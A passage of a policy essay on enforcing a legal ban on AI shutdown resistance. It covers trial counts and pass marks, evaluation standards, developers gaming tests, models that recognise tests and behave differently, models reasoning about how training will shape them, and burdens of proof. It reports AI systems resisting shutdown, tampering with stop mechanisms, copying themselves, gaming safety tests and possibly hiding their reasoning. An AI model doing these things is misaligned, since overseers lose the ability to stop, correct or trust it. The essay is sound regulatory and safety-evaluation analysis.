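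A maximum rate is more honest, but the drafter has to decide whether it applies to the rate that testers observe or to the upper confidence bound on the true rate. Suppose the maximum is 1 per cent and testers run 3,000 independent trials. Applying it to the observed rate allows 30 failures, and an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 per cent would pass slightly more than half the time. Applying it to the upper bound allows about 20 failures. The same agent would then pass only about one time in 20, while an agent with half the permitted rate would still pass about nine times in ten. Using the upper bound seems better for a safety rule because uncertainty counts against the company, which can reduce it by paying for more trials.

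Kaur proposes choosing the number of trials by weighing the harm of releasing an unsafe system against the harm of delaying a safe one. Suppose a regulator judges the first to be 100 times as bad as the second, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 per cent, which is unsafe, or 0.5 per cent, which is safe. It would need 915 trials without a failure to approve the system. If the two rates were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it would need 9,204. The factor of 100 is a political judgement, and the regulator should publish it with the pass mark.

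The third option is to compare the agent with other systems, for example by requiring it to resist no more often than the average product on the market. Every system faces the same scenarios, so nobody has to argue about whether the scenarios are too hard. But an agent that often resists could pass if the rest of the market was just as bad, and a company could fail because its rivals improved. Comparisons also take more data. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 independent prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Comparison is more useful for checking that a new version of a product is no worse than the version the regulator approved.

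A regulator probably shouldn't set the same limit for all conduct. It could allow late stops in up to 1 per cent of cases, but no tampering, deceiving the operator or copying itself after an order in any of 3,000 different scenarios. Even an agent that tampers only once in 10,000 orders would fail the stricter limit about a quarter of the time. That seems acceptable for conduct that can disable the off switch, provided the company can repair the fault and apply again.

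Testing many scenarios raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose the law allows an agent to resist 1 per cent of orders in any scenario, and an agent resists 0.5 per cent in every scenario. Testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each and fail any agent that resists more than once in any scenario. The agent has about a 9 per cent chance of failing a particular scenario, but about a 94 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 30, even though it complies with the law.

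Applying the limit to the total avoids this, since the compliant agent would average only 15 failures in 3,000 trials. But a good total can hide one scenario in which an agent nearly always resists. Testers can guard against that by running new trials of any scenario with five or more failures. They should judge the scenario on the new trials alone, because they chose it for its bad result, which may have been partly bad luck. The compliant agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of triggering even one retest.

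### What evaluators already have

The nearest thing to an international standard is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It supports several steps of the protocol, advising evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, make the test resemble real use, record every change to the procedure, and check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

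However, the document doesn't cover tests of agents or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a shutdown test is both. It also doesn't explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other sources for the rest, including an example protocol from METR. It also recommends existing software such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which includes many public benchmarks. Britain therefore has tools for running and recording thousands of trials, and METR has a worked example of how to test agents, but neither amounts to a legal standard for shutdown.

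The American centre, which is part of NIST, has published the most on method. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". The centre now appears in NIST's notices as CAISSI.

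In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. The guide is voluntary, and NIST expects to write others for further types of test. In a separate report on statistics, NIST used 22 models to try out a method for estimating how a model would do on questions beyond those in a test. A regulator needs this kind of estimate to judge from 30 laboratory files how a model would handle customers' invoices.

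Later American work has addressed other subjects. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a general four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about how much AI helps people do things. NIST also runs a voluntary programme that tests models on data they have not seen. A shutdown test would need unseen data too, but Defense One (2026) reports that the programme is starting with image analysis.

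In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. It has not released the framework to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An unpublished framework may be good enough for cooperation between officials and laboratories, but it can't support a ban, because a company must be able to find out what the law requires.

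Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill calls for "standardized and classified testing", with independent and blind assessments where feasible, but sets no sample size. Classifying the scenarios makes sense, but the number of trials and the scoring rules should be public.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must measure what it is meant to measure, the result must carry over to real conditions, and somebody else must be able to repeat it. These are the right requirements, and the protocol above is one way to meet them. The code lets the developer choose the number of scenarios. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been responsible since 2023 for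 writing technical standards for high-risk systems, including standards on human oversight. A standard on oversight could specify how to check a stop button, but measuring how often a model works against the button is a different task.

Limited independence is a weakness throughout AI safety testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they have selected. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test some models. But a company that picks and pays its tester can drop one that finds too many problems. The federation proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them.

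The scenarios may be the hardest part to obtain. To establish a bound of 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 scenarios if they run each one once, and the scenarios should come from real use. Biyani and colleagues had 50 recorded sessions for their most realistic trials, all from software development. The companies that sell and run agents hold records of how people use them in accounting, pharmacies and power grids. A regulator would need legal power to collect a random sample of those records, and rules to protect the customers whose work is in them.

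## How a shutdown test can be gamed

The protocol works only if everyone involved wants an accurate result, and a developer whose product could become illegal may not want one. The model can also distort the result by detecting the test and behaving differently. The evaluator who writes the scenarios can distort it by making resistance almost unavoidable or almost impossible. Car regulators have long experience with manufacturers gaming tests, and their rules are a useful precedent.

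### The defeat device

US law forbids car makers to fit a "defeat device". The Environmental Protection Agency defines this as a design element that adjusts the emission controls in response to readings such as speed or temperature, and makes them less effective in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect "in normal vehicle operation and use". The main exceptions are for conditions that the official test already includes, protecting the vehicle against damage or accident, and starting the engine. When manufacturers apply for approval, they have to declare and justify any element that adjusts the controls in response to such readings.

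Volkswagen broke this rule with diesel cars sold in the United States from the 2009 model year onward. In the official test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, so its wheels turn while its steering wheel hardly moves. According to the agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise, the software switched to a "road calibration", and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

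Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable analysers to measure three diesel cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet the Volkswagens passed in California's official laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and admitted to the software only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

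A week after issuing the notice, the agency told manufacturers that it might test any car in any conditions drivers could reasonably expect, as well as on the published schedule. The European Union began to require on-road tests of new models in September 2017. Because conditions vary more on roads than in laboratories, it initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

An equivalent rule for AI would forbid any undeclared feature that makes a system less likely to stop in normal use than in the official test. But somebody at Volkswagen wrote the software, whereas a model may learn test-specific behaviour that nobody designed. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how this happened with its o3 model. In tests of whether the model behaved as intended, the share of trials in which it wrote that it was probably in such a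 test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one stage of training, although that stage included no tests of this kind. A lawyer would struggle to call such a habit an "element of design", and an inspector could not find it by searching the company's code.

Testing during normal use is also harder for shutdown resistance than for car emissions. A car produces exhaust whenever its engine runs, but an agent can defy a shutdown order only when somebody gives one.

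### What a developer could do

The simplest way to cheat is to train the model on the test. A developer that has all 3,000 scenarios can fine-tune its agent to stop in each of them, but the agent may still resist elsewhere. Keeping the scenarios secret prevents this. Testers can also measure the problem by writing two matched sets, publishing one and hiding the other. If the agent resists 3 of 3,000 orders in the published set and 60 of 3,000 in the hidden one, its good behaviour hasn't carried over to the scenarios the developer couldn't see.

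But the law shouldn't forbid developers to train on shutdown scenarios, because an honest developer would also use them to repair a faulty agent. The test should be whether the agent also stops in situations that weren't in its training.

Test scenarios don't stay secret for long if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can record every scenario the testers send. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, government testers who had obtained the model's weights could avoid this by running the model on their own machines. Testers who can't do this should treat a scenario as public once they have used it.

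A developer could also submit one version for testing and sell another. Testers can check for this by comparing a cryptographic hash of the tested model's weights with one from the product on sale. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the weights changes. The fingerprint should also cover the system prompt, the safeguards and the surrounding software, because different products can have the same weights. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a hash of the weights alone would be the same for both.

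For a hosted model, the company would normally compute the fingerprint itself, so a dishonest company could send the regulator the right fingerprint while running a different model. To check for this, testers could open ordinary customer accounts under other names and run some of the scenarios there. A few hundred trials would probably reveal that an agent resists 5 per cent of orders in customer accounts and 0.5 per cent in the laboratory. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent, by Kaur's calculation, takes thousands of trials of each version.

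Favourable settings are harder to call cheating. A developer may choose how long the model reasons before it acts, how much randomness its answers contain, and which results to discard. The model card for *GLM-5.3*, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gives an innocent example. For one coding benchmark, the company ran the model at maximum effort and removed some of the benchmark's checks against cheating, which it said could reject valid solutions. It had an AI model inspect the work instead. The company disclosed all this, and it may well have been right about the checks. But a company that faces a ban shouldn't decide alone which checks to remove.

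The regulator could test a random sample of the settings customers use, plus a few of the least favourable ones the product allows. It can't test every combination, so a customer may still be the first to find one that fails the test.

Employees often know about a swapped version or a leaked scenario long before a regulator does. Volkswagen later admitted in its plea agreement that an employee told California officials about its emissions-cheating software in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions. California's SB 53 already protects some AI workers who report dangers or violations, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A shutdown law should protect anyone who reports a distorted test, including contractors and the staff of outside evaluators. Staff can report only what someone has noticed, so this protection works much better against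 fraud than against behavior the model has learned.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

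Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, which they treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Other studies look for signs of unprompted recognition. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tried Chinese models on a test that threatens a model's goals or its continued operation. Within a few months, the Chinese models' evaluation awareness had risen from near zero to close to the American level. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent. These scenarios closely resemble a shutdown test, so a regulator should expect current models to recognise many laboratory shutdown tests.

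Counting how often models mention being tested will miss some cases in which they notice a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open-weight models for a pattern of activity that separates tests from real conversations. They found one in every model, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions gave no hint that the model had noticed a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The signal may also reflect the style of exam questions rather than recognition of a test, so a regulator can't rely on it to check what the model writes.

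Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects what a model does. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43 per cent of records from its automated audits. The figure was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. A regulator would need to know whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and by how much. The card gives little information about that, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out.

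### Does recognition change behaviour?

Suppose an agent never resists shutdown when it thinks it is being tested, but resists 2.5 per cent of shutdown orders when it thinks the situation is real. It recognises 80 per cent of test scenarios and mistakes 10 per cent of real situations for tests, which would give it a score of 0.85 on the scale that Li and colleagues use. In the laboratory it would resist 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 per cent of orders, so it would usually pass a 1 per cent limit. In real use it would resist 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 per cent. More laboratory trials would only measure the 0.5 per cent more precisely.

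Real models behave less neatly, and researchers have tried changing their awareness of being tested to see how they respond. The easiest way is to tell the model. In a quick experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The other results below come from steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. Migliarini and colleagues used steering to check their paired test of self-preservation. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a steering result from an Anthropic system card, and the unofficial web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises another from the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

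| Model | Change | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Told that it was in a benchmark | Cheating on a task fell from 34% to 7% | peralice |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told the same | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% | peralice |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Awareness strengthened | Self-preservation fell from 56.7% to 39.9% | Migliarini and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Awareness weakened | Self-preservation hardly changed | Migliarini and colleagues |
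| An Anthropic model | Awareness weakened | Misaligned behaviour rose moderately | Ivanov |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Awareness weakened | More cooperation with misuse, but little change in self-preservation | *Evaluation Awareness* |

The two Fable results come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a model can start to behave differently in tests from one release to the next. The evidence is more reassuring for self-preservation, the behaviour closest to shutdown resistance. If Nemotron had been concealing self-preservation because it recognised the test, weakening its awareness should have revealed it, and it didn't. But Nemotron used words that suggested awareness in only 0.8 per cent of its normal answers, so there may have been little awareness to weaken.

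Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models sometimes misbehave in tests because they think researchers want to see it. Training models to be more sycophantic (readier to tell people what they want to hear) also made them better at spotting signs of a test. A company could therefore argue that its model resisted only because it knew the shutdown was fake. Measuring the model where it has less reason to suspect a test addresses both this defence and the opposite suspicion, that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

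### Reasoning about training

The usual remedy for a failed shutdown test would be more training, which creates a further difficulty if the model considers training when deciding how to act. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 15, 2026), Højmark and Newman reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape later models. They noticed this while reading records of standard tests at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. For example, GLM-5.3 reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely, and took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had tried to provoke this reasoning, and the scenarios didn't mention training.

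In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They worry about the same reasoning in a model with bad goals. A model that wanted to keep resisting shutdown could obey throughout training, leaving nothing to correct, and then resist after release. They don't report that GLM-5.3 did this. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of a habit of thinking about how training tasks are scored. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes similar reasoning in one of the company's models, which in some cases asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

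Højmark and Newman want evaluators to look for reasoning about tests throughout training, not only in the finished model. A regulator that sees only the finished model can't tell whether training removed a tendency to resist shutdown or taught the model when to hide it. Training the model to stop mentioning tests could make it even harder to tell. In an OpenAI scenario that tests whether a model will falsify a log, reasoning about the scoring or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of trials between a late stage of o3's training and its release. Misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its bad reasoning.

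### Tests that a model can't easily recognise

Scenarios built from real jobs should look less like tests than invented ones. A tester can build one by replaying a record of another model's real work and having the model under test replace the last few messages. But Li and colleagues found that records of work by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge than records of work by GPT or Gemini models, no matter how many of the last messages they regenerated, up to nine. A regulator that used one pool of records for every company could therefore give some models more convincing tests than others. Where it can, it should use records from the same model family as the model under test.

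Stopping live agents would be the closest equivalent to an on-road test. An operator can usually stop an invoice agent and restart it a minute later with little disruption. The regulator could choose a random sample of real sessions, send each a genuine signed shutdown order, and have the operator restart the work afterwards. The model would see no sign of a test, because the customer, the task and the shutdown would all be real. If operators already shut a product down 10,000 times a day, the regulator could collect as many observations in a morning as most laboratory studies do, without any extra stops.

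This wouldn't work for a ventilator or a power grid, where an unnecessary stop could hurt someone. It also comes after release, when an agent that resists can do real damage. The company usually holds the logs, so the regulator would have to receive copies directly from the shutdown mechanism. But monitoring can catch changes that no test before release could. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list gradual drift in a model's behaviour as one of seven signs of a loss of control, and a one-time approval test can't detect later drift.

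Internal measurements could help where live stops are too dangerous. The most promising experiment is by Hua and colleagues (2025). According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The equivalent for Volkswagen would have been to feed the car's computer false steering signals.

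However, Hua and colleagues had built the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. With an ordinary model, testers can't be sure they have found the right pattern. Steering may also disturb other things, so testers should steer the model in unrelated directions too, to see whether any disturbance has the same effect. Steering requires access to the weights, and a steered model is no longer the product that customers use. A regulator could treat a large change under steering as a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't fail a model for that alone.

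### Scenarios written for a result

An evaluator could make resistance look common by using scenarios like those in Anthropic's blackmail study, which left models few options besides failure or harm. An evaluator paid by the company could make resistance look rare, for example by putting the shutdown script where the agent can't reach it. Suppose resistance is impossible in half of 3,000 scenarios, and an agent resists 1.6 per cent of shutdown orders in the rest. Its overall rate is 0.8 per cent, so it passes a test with a 1 per cent limit when it should have failed.

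An evaluator could also game the test through the choice of prompt. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals given in the system prompt significantly influenced GPT-5's deceptive behaviour. Telling an agent that only its task matters could probably make it resist shutdown more often.

Fixing the scoring rules in advance doesn't prevent slanted scenarios or prompts. One safeguard is to have the company, the regulator and an independent body each write a third of the scenarios, then publish the resistance rate for each set. If the agent resists 0.1 per cent of orders in the company's scenarios and 9 per cent in the regulator's, a court would know to examine those two sets. Reviewers could then ask the questions that Anthropic's researchers raise on its Alignment Science Blog about bad behaviour in their own tests, including what alternatives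 the model had and whether it behaves differently in similar scenarios. A scenario in which the agent had no harmless way to protect its work should count for less, and one in which it couldn't have resisted shouldn't count at all.

This still requires judgement, even with reviewers. People who write and review AI tests tend to know one another and share assumptions about what a dangerous model would do, so all three sets could miss the same weakness.

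### An offence of cheating the test

Existing proposals set clearer penalties for refusing a test than for cheating on one. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for failing to take part or hand over materials, but it does not make distorting the result an offence. General criminal law would cover some cheating. After cheating on emissions tests, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy to defraud the United States, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

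A prosecutor who relies on fraud has to prove what people at the company knew and intended. A shutdown law could add a simpler rule that makes it an offence for anyone working for the developer or the evaluator to give testers a version, setting or scenario list that the person knows will make the result misleading. This offence should apply even if the system would have passed an honest test, since otherwise the regulator would have to prove shutdown resistance before it could punish the cheating.

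The second rule would follow the defeat-device definition and depend only on the difference in behaviour, whether an engineer designed it or the model learned it. A developer would have to declare any evidence that its system is less likely to stop in normal use than in the test, and repair the system if the difference is large. This rule should carry repair orders and fines rather than prison, because a company may not know what its model has learned.

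A duty to declare evidence gives companies a reason not to look for any. The law would therefore also have to require them to measure evaluation awareness and its effect on shutdown, using a method the regulator chooses. A company could still do the measurements badly, which is another reason for the regulator to repeat some of them.

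## Who must prove resistance, and how firmly

If an accounting agent fails an honestly run shutdown test, its developer may call the result a false alarm. If both sides bring experts and the judge can't decide which to believe, whoever has the burden of proof loses. A legislature can give that burden to the government or to the developer, or let it shift between them during the case.

### The government proves it, or the developer does

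In an ordinary prosecution or penalty case, the government has to prove the violation. The best reason to keep that rule is that a mistake hurts the company far more than it hurts the officials. If the developer had to prove its innocence, an official who disliked the company could keep asking for one more test. AI companies have some cause to worry about this. Earlier in 2026 the government tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", an attempt the legal-affairs site Lawfare calls "legally dubious". In June the government restricted the company's newest models by a separate order.

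With medicines, the burden of proof falls on the manufacturer instead. Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show through well-controlled trials that a new drug works, not just that it is safe, before selling it. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

Engineers use a safety case for a similar purpose. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began to require one for each offshore oil and gas installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case for the invoice agent might argue that the agent seldom resists, that a separate program will end its processes within 30 seconds if it does, and that an accountant can reverse anything the agent does in that time. A regulator could then accept a mediocre resistance rate if the separate program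 worked well in drills. But the developer writes the argument and may leave out a failure that none of its staff thought of.

It seems fair to make the developer resolve any doubt about whether a system resists shutdown, because the developer knows the system best, profits from it and can test it most cheaply. The case is stronger for a very capable system, because no later penalty could repair the harm from a first act of resistance.

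No number of clean trials can show that an agent will never resist shutdown, so a law that required such proof would ban every agent. Drug regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its known risks and keep monitoring it after approval, rather than demanding proof that it never harms anyone. A shutdown law should likewise require the rate of resistance to be below a stated limit under stated conditions. It would also need a rule on updates, because a developer may change its model every few weeks, while an approved drug stays the same.

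### Presumptions after a failed test or a missing record

A presumption is a compromise in which one side proves a fact that is fairly easy to prove, and the court then assumes a harder one unless the other side rebuts it. A regulator might prove that the agent failed the official test, or that the log for the period in question is missing, and the court would presume that the agent resisted. Without such a rule, a company that expects its records to look bad is better off keeping none.

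The drafter has to specify what the company must do to rebut a presumption of resistance. In US federal civil cases, a presumption normally requires the other side only to produce some evidence, and the party that began with the burden must still persuade the court. One engineer's testimony that the test was faulty could therefore be enough, and the regulator would then have to prove resistance without the presumption. A statute can instead require the company to prove that the agent did not resist.

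A federal judge may presume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. A shutdown law would therefore need its own rule to cover logs lost through carelessness. The rule could presume that a log was unfavourable whenever the law required it and the company can't produce it. The company could then rebut the presumption with another record, such as the control panel's.

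The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, shows how far a legislature can go. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the date as December 9, which a correction in May 2026 changed to December 8. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive.

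A claimant seeking compensation must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and a court can order the company to present that evidence in an easily understandable form. The law firm CMS points out that a defendant will now have to help the claimant, sometimes against its own interest. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can act to keep trade secrets confidential.

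The Directive then adds several presumptions. The examples below concern an agent that checks doses at a hospital pharmacy and keeps approving prescriptions after the pharmacist orders it to stop.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The company withholds the shutdown log |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The law required a working stop button, and the button did nothing |
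| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | The agent ignored three plain orders |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A patient receives an overdose that the agent approved after the order |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model ignored the order |

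The company can rebut all of these. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. Now that shutdown experiments have been published, a developer could hardly argue that nobody knew models might resist, but it might argue that nobody could have found the particular trigger involved.

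Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Under that ruling, if a group of devices fails significantly more often than normal, a court may treat one of them as defective without proof that it was faulty. By analogy, an injured patient could show that the model version resists shutdown unusually often, instead of proving what went wrong in the pharmacy's copy.

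The Directive provides compensation for death, injury and damage to private property or data, so the company with the 400 invoices couldn't use it to recover business losses. It also doesn't punish anyone. American prosecutors could not rely on presumptions as strong as the Directive's. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that a person intends the ordinary consequences of their acts. Ayres and Balkin propose nearly the same presumption for programs. Their presumption could support a fine, but prosecutors could not use it to establish a human defendant's intent.

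### What a failed test is worth

How much a presumption should rest on one failed test depends on how common resistant agents are. Suppose companies sell 1,000 agents, and 100 of them resist shutdown more often than the law allows. A test catches 90 per cent of the resistant agents and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

- The test flags 90 of the 100 resistant agents.
- It also flags 90 of the 900 others.
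- An agent that fails is therefore resistant in 90 cases out of 180, or 50 per cent.

Because harmless agents outnumber resistant ones by nine to one, the chance that an agent flagged by the test is resistant is lower than the 90 per cent many people would guess from the test being right nine times out of ten.

Now the testers give all 180 a second test, equally accurate and fully independent of the first. It flags 81 of the 90 resistant agents and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so an agent that fails both is resistant in 81 cases out of 90, or 90 per cent. The same sum in odds is shorter. A failure is nine times as likely from a resistant agent as from a harmless one (0.9 / 0.1), so each independent failure multiplies the odds by nine:

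1 to 9 → 1 to 1 → 9 to 1.

The burden of proof determines what happens to the 180 agents that failed the first test, half of which are resistant. If the government must show that resistance is more likely than not, a 50 per cent probability falls just short, and all 180 stay on sale, including the 90 resistant ones. If the developer must show that its agent is acceptable, all 180 come off the market, including the 90 harmless ones. A pass is much more reliable than a failure, since only 10 of the 820 agents that passed, or about 1.2 per cent, are resistant.

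Two similar tests are rarely independent, because the same thing can cause false alarms in both. If a harmless agent failed the first test because the shutdown notice looked like part of a puzzle, it will probably fail the next test that uses the same notice. If the second test flags 85 of the 90 resistant agents that failed the first, but also 60 of the 90 harmless ones, then only 85 of the 145 agents that failed both are resistant, or 59 per cent. A prosecutor who told the jury the figure was 90 per cent would be badly wrong, even though each test on its own is as accurate as before.

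Testers can check for this by running both tests on agents they know to be harmless. If each test wrongly flags 10 per cent of them and the two are independent, about 1 per cent should fail both. In the example with the shared notice, 60 of the 900 harmless agents fail both, or 6.7 per cent. A second laboratory helps only if it also changes the scenarios, the shutdown mechanism and the scoring method. Two laboratories that use the same AI model to judge transcripts will share its mistakes.

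The starting figure of 10 per cent matters just as much. If only 1 agent in 100 is resistant, one failure raises the probability to about 8 per cent, and two independent failures raise it to 45 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and a defence lawyer would object that the estimate comes from other companies' products. An expert could avoid this by testifying only that a failure is nine times as likely from a resistant agent as from a non-resistant one, and leaving the starting figure to the court. Forensic scientists often report DNA matches this way. But a juror who doesn't know the starting figure may think "nine times as likely" means a 90 per cent chance that the agent is resistant.

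### Matching the standard to the consequence

A standard of proof is a decision about which mistake is worse. If acting against a harmless system costs W, and failing to act against a resistant one costs H, it makes sense to act when the probability of resistance is above

W / (W + H).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the civil standard of "more likely than not". The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. For an emergency order, failing to shut down a resistant system may be the worse mistake. If a mistaken shutdown of a few days costs $50 million and leaving a resistant system running would cost $450 million, the threshold is 10 per cent.

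| Consequence | Standard that seems to fit | One failed test (50%) | Two independent failures (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short emergency order | Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough where the possible harm is grave | Enough |
| Fine or repair order | More likely than not | Just short | Enough |
| Dissolving the company | Clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the civil and criminal ones | Not enough | Probably enough |
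| Prison | Beyond reasonable doubt | Not enough | Probably not enough |

Courts usually refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, and most would be reluctant to convict anyone on a statistic alone. The percentages also measure a tendency to resist, so they can't prove a particular act of resistance.

The summary by Sanders and Casar sets the harshest penalties, with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Both also apply to attempts to get around the bans. The summary compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This comparison leaves out a difference in proof, because experts rarely disagree about whether an object is a nuclear weapon but could easily disagree about whether a model's resistance rate is 0.8 or 1.2 per cent.

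A prosecutor would also have to prove the defendant's state of mind. If jurors think it 90 per cent likely that the system broke the law and, given that, 90 per cent likely that the defendant, a manager, knew of the risk, the chance that both are true is only 81 per cent.

### The Kill Switch Act's procedure

The U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves out the standard of proof altogether. Its emergency power works in five steps.

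1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and "determines that a covered incident has occurred". The bill doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be, and it requires no hearing.
2. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, which may be a full shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Government inspectors then verify this.
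3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request doesn't stay the order, so the system remains off in the meantime.
4. The Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order.

A company that asks for reconsideration at the last moment could wait a week for a reply, which would come from the official who made the original decision. The bill contains no rule on whether the court can pause the order, but federal appeals courts can normally pause agency orders. The bill also sets no standard for the court's review. Under the usual default, the judges would ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given sensible reasons, and they wouldn't decide for themselves whether the agent had resisted. So it is possible that no one outside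 the government would ever rule on whether the agent had more likely than not resisted.

The argument for this procedure is that hearings take weeks, and a system that is resisting its operator could copy itself in an afternoon. American law has long let officials act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy poultry it considered rotten without holding a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards if the meat had been sound. The bill provides no similar remedy for a company that loses a month's revenue because of a mistaken order, and it sets no end date for the order.

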